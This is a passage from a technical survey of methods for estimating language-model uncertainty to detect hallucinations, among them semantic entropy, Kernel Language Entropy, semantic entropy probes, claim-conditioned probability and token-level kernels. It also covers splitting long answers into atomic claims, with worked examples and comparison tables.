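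The order of the answers can also matter. Suppose the NLI model accepts A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. If B comes first, all three join one cluster and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins it, but the algorithm compares C only with A, so C gets its own cluster and the entropy is again 0.64 nats. True equivalence is transitive, so this happens only when the classifier makes a mistake. Kuhn and colleagues rarely saw this problem when they inspected the clusters.

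### Sample number, temperature and length

Ten samples can miss a meaning. If a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.1, there is a 35 percent chance that none of ten samples contains it and the entropy comes out as zero. With five samples, the chance is 59 percent, and the discrete version can take only seven values, because there are only seven ways to split five answers into clusters by size. *SENECA* (2026) treats this as a general statistical problem of estimating entropy from few observations, and corrects for the missing mass, the total probability of the meanings that the sample missed.

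Drawing more samples takes more compute. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 and found no significant gain beyond ten, while Farquhar and colleagues advise in their blog post that about five are enough. They estimate that the whole method takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating a single answer.

A higher temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. For the OPT models, a temperature of 0.5 worked best. At 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. The NLI model's accuracy fell to 61 percent, and entropy without clustering became a better detector than semantic entropy.

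Length normalisation affects only the version that uses probabilities. To offset the length bias, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which they acknowledge has little theoretical justification. This normalisation also makes the score depend on wording again. Suppose the four answers about France have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each word is one token. "Paris" and "Rome" keep their values, but "It's Paris" rises from 0.3 to 0.55 and "The capital of France is Paris" from 0.2 to 0.76. Counting each wording once and rescaling the values to sum to 1 gives a semantic entropy of 0.21 nats. If the model had written "The capital of France is Rome" instead of "Rome", with the same total probability of 0.1, the entropy would be 0.60 nats, even though the model's uncertainty about the capital would be the same.

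### Degrees of similarity

Clusters are all or nothing. Two answers that nearly agree count as just as different as two unrelated ones, and if each of ten answers forms its own cluster, the discrete version always returns 2.30 nats. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replaced the clusters with a table of similarities between answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Their score, KLE, is the entropy of the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which roughly measure how much weight each independent meaning has:

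$$\mathrm{KLE}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i.$$

For two answers with similarity $z$, the eigenvalues are $(1+z)/2$ and $(1-z)/2$. KLE is 0.69 nats if the answers are unrelated, 0.56 if $z$ is 0.5, and zero if they are equivalent. When every similarity is 0 or 1 and agrees with the clusters, the eigenvalues are the cluster shares, so KLE equals semantic entropy. In the example about France, the eigenvalues are then 0.9 and 0.1.

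An NLI model compares each pair of answers in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to their similarity for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. A further step spreads similarity through the network of answers. Two birth years that contradict each other start with no similarity, which is safer than the word similarities discussed earlier. However, they can gain some if both are linked to a vaguer answer such as "the 1950s".

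Nikitin and colleagues compared methods on 12 models and five datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the gain over semantic entropy was clear for the two largest models. ROC-AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for Llama 2 70B and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Falcon 40B. P(True) also beat semantic entropy on Llama 2 70B, at 0.77.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, avoid both clusters and eigenvalues. For $n$ answers with pairwise similarity $f$, they compute

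$$\mathrm{SNNE}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

The inner sum is large when an answer has close neighbours, so the score is low when most answers resemble other answers. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest neighbours dominate, and its exact value made little difference. The formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy for a suitable choice of $f$.

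The study was motivated by newer models' longer answers, which tend to form more clusters. On the study's questions, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 4.1 words and Llama 2 7B's averaged 2.3. The table gives average ROC-AUCs over five question sets. For KLE, it uses the version that, like SNNE, needs no token probabilities.

| Model | Entropy without clustering | Semantic entropy | KLE | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
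| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

KLE did slightly worse than semantic entropy here, contrary to what Nikitin and colleagues found. The two teams graded answers differently and used partly different models, so it is unclear which result is more typical. On Llama-3.1-8B, clustering by meaning brought no gain. Nguyen and colleagues also found a temperature of 0.5 too low for SNNE with this model, so the best temperature for OPT doesn't carry over to Llama-3.1-8B.

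The SNNE scores use ROUGE-L to measure similarity, which compares words rather than meanings. It is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "Dahl was born in 1956" and "Dahl was born in 1957" have a ROUGE-L of 0.8, while "Dahl was born in 1956" and "The year was 1956" have only 0.44, even though only the second pair agrees on the year. This matters less for answers of one or two words, which the prompts encouraged. But the grading also relied on word overlap with a reference answer, which may have favoured a detector that also uses word overlap.

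In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) cluster answers by the distance between their embeddings instead of using an NLI model. They choose the number of clusters that makes the clusters compact and well separated. They report only a limited loss in performance and argue that the clusters are easier to inspect. However, as with the word similarities discussed earlier, answers with incompatible names or years may end up in the same cluster.

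### Predicting the score from one hidden state

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, reduced the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy. They computed discrete semantic entropy from ten samples for each of many questions, labelled the scores high or low, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples. Training doesn't require reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

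Across models and datasets, the probes detected high semantic entropy with a ROC-AUC between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked only slightly worse on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe can score well just by detecting that type of question.

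Another test suggests that the probes pick up more than question types. Kossen and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA questions without their passages, then tested it with the passages added. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell.

These probes detected wrong answers on familiar datasets about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On unfamiliar datasets they did better, by 0.02 to 0.11 in ROC-AUC depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's hidden states than truth because it is a property of the model itself, while truth depends on the outside world. The probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

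### The doubt that clustering leaves in

In the Dahl example, asking which subject she took her degree in removes most of the claim-order uncertainty before any clustering, because the model no longer has to choose between a subject, a year and a place. If the remaining probabilities keep their proportions, "painting" and "art" have 0.4 each and "sculpture" has 0.2, so the entropy is 1.05 nats. Putting "painting" and "art" in one cluster lowers it to 0.50 nats, all of it claim-value uncertainty. But a strict NLI model would put them in separate clusters, since "art" doesn't entail "painting", and the entropy would stay at 1.05 nats.

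How well semantic entropy removes surface-form uncertainty depends on how well the NLI model recognises equivalent answers. Semantic entropy doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so an ambiguous question or one with several right answers can also score high. Generating a biography reintroduces uncertainty about what to say next, which Farquhar and colleagues address by turning each claim into questions. Kuhn and colleagues note that unimportant words still affect the weight of each cluster in the version that uses probabilities.

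Consistent errors also remain a problem. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. For questions about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that compares clusters from the original image with clusters from a noisy copy. This resembles the with-and-without comparisons covered earlier and is meant to tell apart what the model gets from the image and what it expects from language alone.

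### Conflicting results in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026), is unfavourable to semantic entropy. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five samples per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table shows average ROC-AUCs on the question-answering datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
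| Length-normalised entropy | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy performed worse than entropy without clustering on all four models, the reverse of the 2024 result. This is partly because of the questions. Some were multiple-choice, which left clustering little variation in wording to remove, and others came with a passage, a format that Farquhar and colleagues deliberately avoided.

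Having only five samples probably hurts too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SelfCheckGPT used the same five and did better. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples contradict the particular answer the user receives. Semantic entropy is a property of the question, so it is the same whichever answer the user receives. If nine samples mean Paris and one means Rome, the entropy is 0.33 nats even when the user gets "Rome". Perplexity also scores the actual answer, and it needs no extra samples.

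The probes outperformed the score they were trained to predict by 0.18 on Llama-3.1-8B and matched it on Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Kossen and colleagues found the probes weaker than the score. Perhaps a probe trained on many questions averages out some of the noise in scores from five samples.

Li and colleagues had models write out their reasoning on arithmetic problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.51, while a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.75. Two worked solutions rarely entail each other in full, even if they reach the same number, so clustering whole solutions probably hides agreement between their final answers.

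Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that use only the text a model produces, including semantic entropy, KLE and SNNE. Their models included DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are larger or newer than most in this literature. No method was consistently best. Methods that compare rival answers generally did well, as did methods that combine signals such as agreement among samples and the model's stated confidence.

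## Comparing the alternatives at a single word

Semantic entropy methods find alternative answers by generating several. Methods that compare the alternatives at a single word need only one generation, because the next-token distribution already contains them. The hard part is deciding which alternatives would have changed the stated fact and which would have changed only the wording or topic.

### Agreeing, contradicting and neutral words

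Suppose a model has written "She qualified as a" and continues with "doctor". The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | the word that comes out |
| physician | 0.15 | entails it |
| lawyer | 0.15 | contradicts it |
| nurse | 0.10 | contradicts it |
| young | 0.20 | neutral |
| senior | 0.10 | neutral |

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), the score that Fadeeva and colleagues built from such labels, counts "physician" as agreement and leaves out "young" and "senior", which don't name a profession:

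$$\mathrm{CCP}(\text{doctor})=\frac{0.30+0.15}{0.30+0.15+0.15+0.10}=\frac{0.45}{0.70}=0.64.$$

The raw probability of "doctor" is only 0.30, which is a surprisal of 1.7 bits. Of these, 0.5 bits come from naming a profession at all, 0.6 from choosing "doctor" over "physician", and 0.6 from saying the person is a doctor rather than a lawyer or nurse, which is the only part CCP keeps.

The formula comes from a conditional probability. Let $M$ be the meaning of the text once the word is in place, and $C$ the kind of fact it states, such as a profession. CCP is meant to be the probability of the meaning given the kind of fact:

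$$P(M\mid C,\text{context})=\frac{P(M,C\mid\text{context})}{P(C\mid\text{context})}.$$

Fadeeva and colleagues assume that each meaning belongs to only one kind of fact. The numerator then reduces to $P(M\mid\text{context})$, the total probability of all words that give the text this meaning. The denominator is the total probability of all words that state the same kind of fact. If $E$ is the set of words that entail the generated word, including the word itself, and $R$ the set that contradict it, then

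$$\mathrm{CCP}(w)=\frac{\sum_{w'\in E}p(w'\mid\text{context})}{\sum_{w'\in E\cup R}p(w'\mid\text{context})}.$$

An NLI model sorts the alternatives by checking whether the text containing each one entails the text containing the generated word. The direction of entailment matters in the Dahl example. A strict classifier labels "art" neutral towards "painting", which gives "painting" a CCP of 0.25/0.375 = 0.67. A more lenient one counts "art" as agreeing, which gives 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the model had written "art" instead, both "painting" and "sculpture" would entail it, and the CCP of "art" would be 1. This is sensible because the vaguer claim is true in either case.

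### From a word to a claim

Models generate tokens, but CCP compares whole words. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore used beam search, which follows several continuations at once, to find the ten most likely words at each position. They gave every word on NLTK's stop list a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product over its words:

$$U=1-\prod_{w\in\text{claim}}\mathrm{CCP}(w).$$

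Suppose "qualified" has a raw probability of 0.2, because many other verbs would fit, and a CCP of 0.9. If the function words are nearly certain, the raw uncertainty of "She qualified as a doctor" is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, while CCP gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.42.

As with the stop-word filters, doubt about words such as "not" and "before" therefore can't enter the score.

### Biographies in four languages

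In 2024, Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on the biographies described in the first section, using models that are now several generations old. The automatic labels came from FActScore. The table compares CCP with the best of four other scores: raw probability, perplexity, maximum token entropy and P(True).

| Model | False claims | ROC-AUC, CCP | ROC-AUC, best other | PR-AUC, CCP | PR-AUC, best other |
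|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 28.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna 13b | 21.8% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Jais 13b | 15.7% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.6% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

CCP had the best ROC-AUC for every model, by 0.04 to 0.07. But its PR-AUC was only just better than guessing for Vicuna, though it reached twice the guessing level for Jais.

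The gain can come from cases like one in the paper, where a model wrongly wrote that Madonna had won 20 Grammy Awards. CCP flagged the number, while raw probability flagged a claim that was true. CCP works well on numbers because a different number usually contradicts the one in the text. But it also raised false alarms. Human annotators judged it true that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute, yet CCP gave that claim the highest possible uncertainty, 1.0.

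Two annotators checked 100 of Vicuna's claims against Wikipedia. On these labels, CCP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore itself and 0.69 for token entropy. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can compete with a tool that looks facts up. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 30 of the claims were false and a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. FActScore is also at a disadvantage on a ranking measure like ROC-AUC, because it gives yes-or-no verdicts and can't rank claims that receive the same verdict.

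Measured against human labels in other languages, CCP had a ROC-AUC of 0.64 for Yi 6b in Chinese, 0.66 for Jais and 0.56 for GPT-4 in Arabic, and 0.68 for Vikhr 7b in Russian. It beat the other scores each time, but only narrowly in Chinese, where P(True) reached 0.63, and on GPT-4's text, where raw probability reached 0.55. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute the low GPT-4 results to the small share of false claims. Only about 15 of the 200 claims were false, which makes the ROC-AUC unreliable but shouldn't by itself make it low.

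All the scores became less accurate as the evaluation included more of each biography. They were usually most accurate on claims from the first two sentences, less accurate on the first five and least accurate on the whole text. Biographies tend to start with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, and the share of supported claims in Vicuna's biographies fell as the text went on. CCP remained the most accurate score in most of these comparisons, but not on the first sentences of GPT-3.5-turbo's biographies.

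### Which parts of the method matter

Fadeeva and colleagues also changed one part of CCP at a time, using Vicuna's biographies.

| Version | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard CCP | 0.66 |
| Function words scored like other words | 0.63 |
| Five alternatives instead of ten | 0.64 |
| NLI model sees only the two words | 0.64 |
| NLI model sees the whole sentence so far | 0.59 |
| Lowest word score instead of the product | 0.64 |
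| NLI model with 22 million parameters instead of 350 million | 0.66 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error of about 0.03 or more, but changing the amount of context had a larger effect. Standard CCP gives the NLI model only the earlier words that belong to the same claim. When the model received the whole sentence so far, it labelled far too many alternatives as entailment, apparently because the two texts were identical except for one word. CCP then did no better than raw probability, which scored 0.60.

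Setting the scores of function words to 1 helped CCP but not raw probability, whose performance fell from 0.60 to 0.59. Perhaps CCP benefits less from removing grammatical uncertainty than from skipping comparisons the NLI model can't make sensibly, such as "She qualified as a" with "She qualified as the".

Performance stopped improving at about eight alternatives. OpenAI's interface returned only five, and Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that this limit lowered CCP's score on GPT-3.5-turbo. Given the loss of 0.02 with Vicuna, the limit probably explains only a small part of the gap between GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.58 and the other models' scores.

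### Three assumptions behind the ratio

The derivation requires each meaning to have a single kind of fact, but one word may not determine the meaning. Suppose the text so far is "Dahl worked in", and the model gives "oil" probability 0.4 and "watercolour" 0.2. Suppose also that half of the 0.4 comes from continuations about paint and half from continuations about the oil industry. The CCP of "oil" is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, but among continuations about what Dahl painted with, its share is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

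The method also assumes that an NLI model can judge an unfinished sentence. Such models learn mostly from complete sentences, and Fadeeva and colleagues call for more careful study of their performance on unfinished ones. Even a perfect classifier would lack information about how the sentence continues. "She qualified as a young" is neutral towards "She qualified as a doctor", but the next word might be "doctor" or "lawyer". The total probability that she is a doctor would be 0.75 if "young" and "senior" always led to "doctor", and 0.45 if they never did. CCP's value of 0.64 is right only if the continuations after these adjectives divide in the same proportion as the other alternatives.

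Neutral labels can also hide uncertainty because many facts don't exclude each other. Suppose a model writes that Dahl exhibited in Paris but gives Berlin, Rome and Vienna the same probability. A strict classifier labels the other three cities neutral, since a painter can exhibit in all four. CCP is then 1, even though Paris may be a guess. A real classifier may well label two cities as contradictory, so the score depends on how the classifier was trained.

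Finally, the important rivals must be among the ten words used to calculate CCP. The cutoff does little harm when all ten words are rivals. With a hundred equally likely birth years, each has a true share of 0.01 and a CCP of 0.1, which still indicates strong doubt. The cutoff does more harm when neutral words fill the list. If the ten most likely words after "She qualified as a" were "doctor" and nine adjectives, CCP would be 1, however much total probability "lawyer", "nurse" and other professions had below the cutoff.

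### An independent test and a difference in the code

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They scored whole responses instead of single claims. These are the average ROC-AUCs for CCP and for the raw probability of the response.

| Task | CCP | Raw probability |
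|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Long factual answers | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Questions about things that don't exist | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Responses based on a supplied text | 0.61 | 0.64 |

CCP was one of the two scores that best combined a high average with a steady rank across tasks and models. As expected, its advantage was largest on tasks that leave a model more choice about what to say, and it almost disappeared on short answers. CCP's results were very uneven on responses based on a supplied text. It reached 0.76 for Mistral, but among responses of similar length it was near or below chance for both Llama models.

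The two scores ranked responses in much the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.78, so sorting the alternatives appears to adjust the raw probability more than replace it.

Agnimo and colleagues also checked the code in LM-Polygraph, the library in which Fadeeva and colleagues released CCP. The version they ran gives the NLI model isolated tokens instead of texts with one word replaced, and combines the labels from both directions. Judging by the earlier experiment without context, this may have little effect on performance. A second difference could matter more: if the token in the text isn't among the ten most likely, the code uses the most likely token instead. CCP then measures doubt about a word that isn't in the text. Greedy decoding avoids this problem, but it can arise when a model samples its output or scores text that another model wrote, as on HalluEntity, where CCP did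 poorly. Agnimo and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

### Finding contradictions with word counts

The NLI model has to compare about ten alternatives at every position. Fadeeva and colleagues found that this added 8 percent to the running time, or 3 percent with the smallest classifier, but later tests found much larger increases. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) replaced the NLI model with word counts from Wikipedia. Its method, KTC, scores each token in four steps.

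The first step estimates whether two candidate tokens contradict each other. Before scoring any text, the method counts which tokens appear directly before or after each token in Wikipedia, and keeps the most frequent ones, usually three to five. For candidates $i$ and $j$ with neighbour sets $N_i$ and $N_j$, the non-contradiction score is

$$w_{ij}=1-\frac{|N_i\cap N_j|}{\min(|N_i|,|N_j|)}.$$

When a model writes a price beginning "$1,", either "699" or "499" can come next. These tokens share many neighbours, so $w_{ij}$ is low and the method treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so their $w_{ij}$ is near 1. If one token is the beginning of another, the method sets $w_{ij}$ to 1, because the model can still complete the longer word. KTC thus treats close substitutes as contradictory, whereas similarity-adjusted surprisal gave a word credit for them.

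In the second step, the 24 most likely candidates become the nodes of a graph, with $w_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between two of them. Let $A$ be the table of these strengths and $D$ a diagonal table with each candidate's total. The method then computes a heat kernel:

$$L=D-A,\qquad \kappa=\exp(-\tau L).$$

The kernel describes how heat placed on one candidate spreads along the links in time $\tau$. Heat passes between strongly linked candidates but not between contradictory ones.

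The third step brings in the model's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 and placed on the diagonal of a table $\Pi$. The last step takes the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, as in Kernel Language Entropy:

$$M=\frac{\Pi^{1/2}\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2}}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Pi^{1/2}\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2})},\qquad \mathrm{KTC}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i.$$

This quantity is called von Neumann entropy. It is zero if one candidate has all the probability and low if the likely candidates don't contradict each other.

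Suppose two candidates have probability 0.5 each, the other 22 have almost none, and $\tau$ is 0.3. If all the candidates completely contradict one another, KTC is 0.69 nats, the same as ordinary token entropy. If every pair has a score of 0.86, KTC is 0.11 nats. When Dentan and colleagues checked the word counts, 0.86 was the average score for 100 pairs of synonyms, such as "car" and "automobile". Pairs of European countries averaged 0.475, which would give a KTC of 0.53 nats.

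The same check showed that KTC identifies some kinds of rivals poorly. Months averaged 0.24, low enough to count as rivals, but animals averaged 0.83 and computer hardware 0.76, not far below the synonyms. The score is also the same in every sentence, although "doctor" and "nurse" are rivals after "She qualified as a" and needn't be after "She worked with a".

Improbable candidates can also distort the result, because heat spreads through them before the probabilities enter the calculation. If the two likely candidates contradict each other completely but all other pairs have a score of 1, the other 22 candidates connect them, so KTC is only 0.08 nats. This is unlikely for a price, where most of the 24 candidates are probably numbers, but it could happen where a name competes with many other kinds of continuation.

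### Speed and precision against CCP

Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on text by 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. They used one set of 9,359 claims labelled by humans and another of 19,884 labelled automatically. In the table, "precision" is the average precision while a detector catches the first 20 percent of false claims. Each figure is for the best setting tried.

| Method | ROC-AUC, human labels | Precision, human labels | ROC-AUC, automatic labels | Precision, automatic labels |
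|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTC | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| CCP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| SAR | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

KTC added 5.6 percent to generation time on an ordinary processor. To reach a similar ROC-AUC, CCP added 46 percent with a graphics processor and 369 percent without one. KTC's gain in precision is less certain than its saving in time. It led CCP by 0.09 on the human-labelled set, but Dentan and colleagues had picked its eight best settings out of 30 on that set. With those settings fixed, the lead disappeared on the second set. The researchers suspect this is due to errors in the automatic labels, which affect the results most when a detector flags few claims, but some of the first lead may also have come from tuning.

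Plain token entropy did nearly as well as either method in ROC-AUC and took half as long as KTC. In another experiment, KTC had a PR-AUC of 0.476 over the full range of recall. Without the contradictions, KTC reduces to token entropy over the 24 candidates, which had a PR-AUC of 0.452. Using the contradictions without the probabilities gave 0.404.

CCP's results also depended heavily on the NLI model. With the smallest one tested, its ROC-AUC on the human-labelled set fell to about 0.57, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues had lost nothing with an even smaller classifier. The tested model's name ends in "binary", which suggests that it only distinguishes entailment from everything else. If so, CCP could not separate contradictory words from neutral ones, and the drop would be weak evidence about small classifiers in general. Dentan and colleagues had also found, using the MUCH benchmark, that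 CCP and SAR did poorly outside English, especially in Spanish.

### Adding up the probability of near-synonyms

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, avoid both NLI and word counts by using the model's own token embeddings. Before scoring anything, they sort the vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar embeddings. One cluster contains "TV", "television" and their variants, and another contains "plane", "airplane" and "aircraft". The clustering takes 1 to 34 minutes and is needed only once per model.

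At each step of an answer, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the generated token's cluster. It also includes any token that matches the beginning of the text that follows. If the answer continues with "television", for example, "tele" counts as agreement even if the model generated the word as a single token. With $T_i$ for the tokens that agree at step $i$, the uncertainty of the answer is

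$$U=1-\prod_i\sum_{t\in T_i}p(t\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

The sum corresponds to the numerator of CCP, but the method has no denominator. If "doctor" and "physician" share a cluster, "doctor" scores 0.45 in the earlier example instead of 0.64, because "young" and "senior" still lower its score. The method therefore removes some surface-form uncertainty but keeps claim-order uncertainty. This matters less for short answers, which are the only kind the tests used. The table averages ROC-AUCs over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

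| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| CCP | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, five extra samples | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Raw probability | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Clustering matched CCP and took about 98 percent less extra time, adding 0.5 to 7 percent to generation time, while CCP added 62 to 221 percent. Both beat semantic entropy here, and clustering took a small fraction of the time semantic entropy did. But raw probability was already strong, and on TriviaQA it trailed by less than 0.02. *The First Token Knows* (2026) describes an even simpler score for short answers, the entropy over the 100 most likely candidates at the first content token, with no grouping by meaning.

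Most of the gain on Natural Questions came from the clusters. With Qwen2.5-7B, removing them lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.827 to 0.777, while removing only the prefix matching lowered it to 0.826. The clusters ignore context, so a word with two meanings can be grouped with words that match the wrong one. Cao and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because a model rarely assigns much probability to a word whose meaning doesn't fit the sentence.

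That argument doesn't cover rival facts, which fit the sentence equally well. Cao and colleagues kept numerals out of the clusters because numbers with similar embeddings aren't equal, but the same is true of months, cities and surnames. With the largest vocabulary they used, a cluster holds nine or ten tokens on average, and the method could put "June" and "July" in the same one. A model that splits its probability between the two months would then look certain. KTC treats words with similar neighbours as rivals, so it would probably detect the uncertainty.

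## Splitting a long answer into claims and testing each one

A biography can contain thirty facts, some right and some wrong. One score for the whole text can't show which facts to doubt, and scores for single words don't show which statement is wrong. Many methods for long answers therefore split the text into short claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, and estimate the model's uncertainty about it. Some then map each claim's score back to the original text.

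Claim-conditioned probability can score a claim by multiplying the scores of its words. Most methods in this section instead generate new text and check whether it agrees with the claim, so they don't need token probabilities.

### Atomic facts

Much of this work builds on the atomic fact, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) defined in *FActScore* as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse for their purpose, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

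They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model made a first split of each text, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared every fact with Wikipedia. If $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of facts in an answer $y$, the answer's score is the share that Wikipedia supports:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported}].$$

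ChatGPT's answers contained 34.7 facts on average and scored 58.3 percent. InstructGPT, an older model, scored 42.5 percent, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5 percent. The formula gives every fact the same weight and doesn't penalise omissions. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. The tests of uncertainty scores below use similar automatic checks to decide which claims are true.

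### One sentence, two splits

The result depends on how the splitter divides the text into claims. For example, a model might write "Dahl studied painting in Oslo until 1931 under Halvorsen", where only the teacher's name is wrong. The CCP might be 0.9 for "painting", 0.9 for "Oslo", 0.8 for "1931", 0.6 for "Halvorsen" and 1 for every other word.

| Split | Claim | True? | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
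| Coarse | Dahl studied painting in Oslo until 1931 | yes | 0.35 |
| Coarse | Dahl studied under Halvorsen | no | 0.40 |
| Fine | Dahl studied painting | yes | 0.10 |
| Fine | Dahl studied in Oslo | yes | 0.10 |
| Fine | Dahl studied until 1931 | yes | 0.20 |
| Fine | Dahl studied under Halvorsen | no | 0.40 |

The same sentence is 50 percent accurate with the coarse split and 75 percent accurate with the fine one. A detector that flags claims scoring above 0.3 raises a false alarm only with the coarse split, because the small uncertainties in three words add up.

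Splitting an answer into claims can also count one error twice. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt whose sample split lists three overlapping claims about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was the Command Module Pilot, the pilot for Apollo 11, and the pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If only the mission were wrong, the second and third claims would both be false.

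The number of claims depends heavily on the splitting method. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a range from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that a system's FActScore also changes with the method, and warns that a higher score doesn't mean a better split. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. The choice between grading claims and grading sentences matters even more. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72 percent of the claims were correct but only 46 percent of the sentences, since one unsupported detail can make a whole sentence count as incorrect.

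Outright mistakes in splitting are less of a problem. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text, 13 that readers couldn't interpret without more context, and three omissions. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, had problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 splits. Five slightly changed the meaning, and three left a sentence only partly split. Correcting them all changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average.

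### Claims that lose their context

A claim can be too small to identify its subject. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that contains the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". The claim has to identify her as the footballer as well as name her, because evidence about another Ann Jansson could otherwise seem to support it.

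Adding too much detail is also harmful. If the claim includes Jansson's birth date and club, a document that confirms the medal but omits the birth date no longer supports the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore look for a "molecular" fact, which adds just enough detail to make the claim unambiguous. They prefer the detail that the most documents are likely to mention. In their method, GPT-4 Turbo first uses its stored knowledge to identify whether several people or things share the name and which detail, such as a profession, would distinguish them. It then rewrites the claim with that detail.

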